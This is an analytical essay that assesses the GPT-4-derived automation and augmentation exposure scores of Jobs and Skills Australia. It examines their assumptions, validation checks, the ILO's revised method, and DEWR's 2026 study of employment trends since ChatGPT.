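Jobs and Skills Australia adopted the ILO's method and four of its assumptions: workplaces use the technology fully, people work in a high-income country, GPT-4 probably leans towards optimism about technology, and no new jobs appear. Only GPT-4's optimism is likely to have raised the scores much. The other three assumptions mainly limit what readers can conclude from the scores.

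### The four assumptions

JSA assumes full adoption, although it expects actual automation and augmentation to be lower. Its prompts did not mention adoption, so the assumption probably did not change GPT-4's ratings, but it does make the ratings a poor guide to how much work is changing. If only half the firms that could automate their filing did so, the filing clerks' automation score would still be 0.76, even though far less filing would move to software than under full adoption.

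Gmyrek and colleagues had GPT-4 score tasks separately for high-income and low-income countries, and found the differences too small to justify keeping both sets. They used the high-income scores, which suit Australia but push up the estimates for poorer countries, where patchy electricity and internet access hold back adoption. Any overestimate for Australia is probably slight, although JSA reports above-average digital exclusion in remote areas.

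If GPT-4 overestimates what technology can do, that would push the scores up. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that technology experts tend to make this mistake, and that GPT-4 almost certainly learned from earlier automation studies that made it too. Those studies often gave garment production a high risk of automation, but people still do the sewing because machines struggle with soft fabric.

The ILO researchers also reviewed their 3,123 task scores by hand and found no bias in one direction. Typing tasks scored consistently high and manual tasks consistently low. This is good evidence that the order of the scores is sensible, but weaker evidence about their level, because a reviewer would struggle to notice if every score were 0.1 too high. When the researchers had GPT-4 score five tasks 100 times each, the standard deviations did not exceed 0.05, but scores can be consistent and still be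 too high.

Even a small bias in GPT-4's scores would matter for JSA's headline figures. The highest automation scores in the study are 0.81, for keyboard operators and telemarketers, and 0.76, for filing and registry clerks. If GPT-4 overstated every score by 0.1, correcting the error would leave only keyboard operators and telemarketers in the high band, and the share of workers in high-automation occupations would fall from 4% to a small fraction of that.

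Because the scores leave out new jobs, anyone who reads them as a forecast of total employment will get too gloomy a picture, though the omission doesn't change the score of any existing task. Gmyrek and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in the 1940s. However, new jobs may go to different people from those who lose the old ones.

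### What the scores leave out

The scores don't reflect regulation, social norms or the value of human contact, which Jobs and Skills Australia says may keep a task with people even if software could do it. One of its examples is communicating sensitive news. A hospital could use software to tell patients about a serious diagnosis, but many patients would want to hear it from a doctor. The automation scores are therefore too high as predictions of what employers will do. The omissions matter less for augmentation, since the doctor could still use AI to prepare for the conversation.

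The scores also leave out the quality of AI's work. JSA acknowledges that in some cases the technology will have to improve, for instance in accuracy, to reach the current estimates. This is hard to reconcile with its definition of exposure as the feasible use of current technology. If a tool still makes too many mistakes to keep a centre's accounts, a score of 0.7 for that task partly reflects the abilities of a future tool.

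JSA adds that the scores give no direct insight into wages or employment, which also depend on adoption, costs and demand.

### How the scores date

JSA says its exposure scores reflect a point in time and expects them to change as the technology develops, especially as generative AI is combined with robotics. AI agents are programs that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In August 2025, JSA thought they were much more likely to automate structured, predictable and low-risk tasks, many of which might already count as exposed. Its consultations suggested that more complex work would still need people for judgment, accountability and context. JSA also thought agents might increase augmentation, as workers spend more time managing them.

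AI agents have already moved well beyond the structured office tasks that JSA expected them to take on first. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects, which usually take more judgment than those tasks, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The highest score rose from 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 to 41.3% in results that Anthropic published in November 2026. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it has little bearing on looking after children or repairing a roof.

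The ILO researchers' claim that their scores are probably an upper bound on exposure applied to the technology of 2023. Because of this progress, a score that was too high for GPT-4 could be too low for an agent released three years later.

Advances in AI since the study make its scores less reliable for some uses than for others. In *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) notes that better AI is a problem for its own analysis only if it changes how occupations rank against each other. If every automation score should now be 0.2 higher, the ranking would stay the same, but JSA's finding that 79% of workers are in occupations with low or very low automation scores would no longer hold, because it depends on fixed cut-offs.

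Progress has probably not been that even. Gmyrek and colleagues found in the ILO's 2025 update that exposure had risen in some highly digitised professional and technical occupations, while clerical work remained the most exposed. The ranking of office and technical jobs is therefore likely to become outdated sooner than the broad contrast between office and manual work.

### The check against online opinion

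JSA looked for outside data to test its scores but found that established data were rare. Its main quantitative check used Will Robots Take My Job, a website that collects opinions on whether robots could replace particular occupations. Jobs and Skills Australia treats these as the views of workers and compares them with its own automation scores and with the Felten scores. To illustrate the comparison, it lists nine occupations, chosen for their high scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

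| Occupation | Website opinion | JSA automation | Felten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard operators | 91 | 81 | 61 |
| Telemarketers | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Bank workers | 88 | 54 | 60 |
| Information officers | 82 | 66 | 76 |
| Filing and registry clerks | 68 | 76 | 55 |
| Tourism and travel advisers | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| University lecturers and tutors | 44 | 43 | 90 |
| Management and organisation analysts | 35 | 53 | 90 |
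| Judicial and legal professionals | 28 | 34 | 92 |

In JSA's overall comparison, the correlation with opinion was only 0.25 for its own scores and -0.125 for the Felten scores. The correlations in this table are stronger, at about 0.78 and -0.48 respectively, but a handful of extreme cases can make agreement look much stronger than it is.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation of 0.25 gives 0.0625, so differences in JSA's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in opinion. If both sets of numbers followed bell curves, two occupations picked at random would come in the same order on both measures about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

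JSA does not report how many occupations it compared. If there were around 350, the margin of error would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.35, so the relationship is probably real but weak. The weakness could come from JSA's ratings or from the website's votes. The votes are noisy, especially for occupations with few of them, and the site's visitors are not a representative sample of workers.

The question on the website is also broader than the one JSA put to GPT-4. For example, a truck driver may worry about self-driving vehicles, which a generative AI score should ignore. JSA handled this by treating opinion about robots as opinion about automation as a whole.

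At best, the check can show that the scores roughly match popular beliefs about which jobs machines will replace, not that those beliefs are right. Visitors and GPT-4 may also have picked up their views from the same source, years of articles predicting that machines would replace telemarketers but not judges.

The comparison with the Felten scores is less useful than it looks because those scores do not separate replacement from assistance. Their negative correlation with opinions about replacement mostly confirms that they measure something different. The website also provides no test of JSA's augmentation scores, and half of JSA's main finding depends on them.

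### Consultations and the ILO's newer method

JSA also showed the scores to its steering group, to the Ministerial Advisory Board and to the ILO. Experts can catch an implausible score in this kind of review, but JSA does not describe any systematic rating by these groups. It reports that the results "align strongly" with its consultations, in which people expected AI to transform work more than to automate it on a large scale. But broad agreement that jobs will change would fit many different sets of scores.

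In its feedback, the ILO noted that JSA's approach aligned with its own and pointed to the revised method it had published in May 2025, which adds human ratings. Gmyrek and colleagues developed this method with NASK, a Polish national research institute, starting from the nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's occupational classification. They asked 1,640 employed people to rate how far AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group, and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task.

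A smaller group of Polish and international experts then reviewed a large sample of these tasks and adjusted scores over several rounds of discussion. The researchers fed the results into an AI system that predicted scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for the international list used in 2023. JSA describes the system as retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the model looks up relevant human ratings before it gives a score.

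Human ratings give the model an outside reference for how high a score should be, which better prompts cannot provide, and they come from people who know the work. They are still judgments about potential, and someone who knows bookkeeping well may know little about AI. The experts' review helps with that, although experts may bring back some of the optimism that worried the ILO.

Some of the 2023 findings held under the newer method. Clerical jobs were still the most exposed, and in high-income countries 9.6% of women's employment fell into the highest exposure group, compared with 3.5% of men's. This gives some support to the same patterns in JSA's results, but not to its exact percentages. JSA says a future study could use the newer method if it collects ratings from Australian workers.

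### Employment since ChatGPT

In July 2026, DEWR examined whether employment had grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 in occupations with higher JSA automation scores. The study covers 355 occupations over 45 quarters, from February 2015 to February 2026.

DEWR first divided the occupations into five equal groups by automation score. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth and by 9.5% in the least exposed. The gap is consistent with AI holding back hiring, but the most exposed group's share of total employment was already falling before ChatGPT was released. Many occupations in that group involve routine office work, which has been declining for decades.

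To allow for earlier trends, DEWR used a statistical model. In simplified form:

log(expected employment) = occupation effect + quarter effect + S × (β_pre × t_pre + β_post × t_post + β_shift × D)

S is the occupation's automation score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The occupation effect accounts for differences in occupation size, and the quarter effect captures shocks that hit all occupations equally. The two t terms count quarters before and after ChatGPT's release, and each is zero in the other period. D is 1 after the release and 0 before, which allows for a sudden jump. The result of interest is β_post minus β_pre, the change in the relationship between exposure and employment growth.

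Before ChatGPT, there was no statistically significant relationship between exposure and employment growth. Afterwards, each extra standard deviation of exposure went with employment growth about 0.14 percentage points lower per quarter than the earlier relationship implied. Over 13 quarters, this adds up to employment about 2% lower than the model implies it would have been on its earlier path, with a margin of error from roughly 0.3% to 3.4%, though employment in these occupations did not necessarily fall.

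DEWR then replaced JSA's scores with two American measures, the 2021 version of the Felten scores and a measure from Anthropic. Anthropic's measure is based on people's actual use of its Claude models and gives extra weight to automated use. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if nothing had really changed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

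| Exposure measure | Three most exposed occupations | Occupations with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSA automation | Keyboard operators; telemarketers; filing and registry clerks | 355 | 0.018 |
| Felten | Actuaries, mathematicians and statisticians; purchasing and supply logistics clerks; accountants | 267 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic | Call or contact centre workers; keyboard operators; sales representatives | 264 | 0.95 |

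The estimate was still negative with the Felten scores, but smaller and not statistically significant, and it was close to zero with Anthropic's. DEWR calls this the main reason for caution about its result. The comparison is imperfect because both American measures had to be converted to Australian occupations. About a quarter of the occupations were lost in the conversion, and the smaller sample makes any real relationship harder to detect.

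Other variations gave mixed results. The estimate stayed negative in just over 95% of 1,000 trials with resampled occupations, and it grew when DEWR started the second period a year later, as one might expect if firms took time to adopt AI. It was no longer significant when DEWR left out the COVID-19 period. It was similar but not quite significant when DEWR used hours worked instead of employment, and positive but not significant when it used job advertisements. DEWR found no relationship using ordinary least squares, a more common method that it considers less suitable for these data.

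### What the employment data can test

The study is a reasonable test of whether JSA's scores are useful for monitoring. The scores sort occupations into groups whose employment trends have differed since 2022, and DEWR can use them to check consistently whether the difference grows.

This does not make them valid measures of exposure. An accurate score could show no link with employment if few firms had adopted AI, or if cheaper output had raised demand enough to keep people in work. Software and applications programmers are in DEWR's most exposed fifth, yet their employment rose by 25% after November 2022. An inaccurate score could show a link if it happened to be high for occupations that were weakening for other reasons, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. DEWR warns against assuming that an exposure measure is valid because it produces a significant result.

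DEWR rescaled the scores, so its model would give the same result even if GPT-4 had rated every task 0.1 too high. The DEWR study therefore cannot support JSA's estimate that 4% of workers are in high-automation occupations. It also does not test the augmentation scores, because it did not use them.

DEWR calls the method behind the automation scores "robust, defensible" and considers the scores the most appropriate for its analysis, because they follow Australia's occupational structure, focus on automation and are not limited to the use of one company's AI product. But it also describes any such measure as "inherently speculative and imprecise". It criticises the scores for reflecting an earlier generation of AI, not accounting for the relative importance of tasks, and depending on the prompt and the model, whose training may have introduced biases.

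These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the word "robust", at least if it means another reasonable method would give much the same answer. DEWR prefers the scores because they fit its question, which is a good reason to use them but does not show how accurate they are.

In a November staff note for the Reserve Bank of Australia, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026) also uses JSA's automation scores to group occupations, and finds tentative signs of weaker outcomes in the more exposed ones, particularly for younger workers. The note does not represent the bank's official view. It is also not independent confirmation of the scores, since it starts from the same GPT-4 ratings as DEWR's study.
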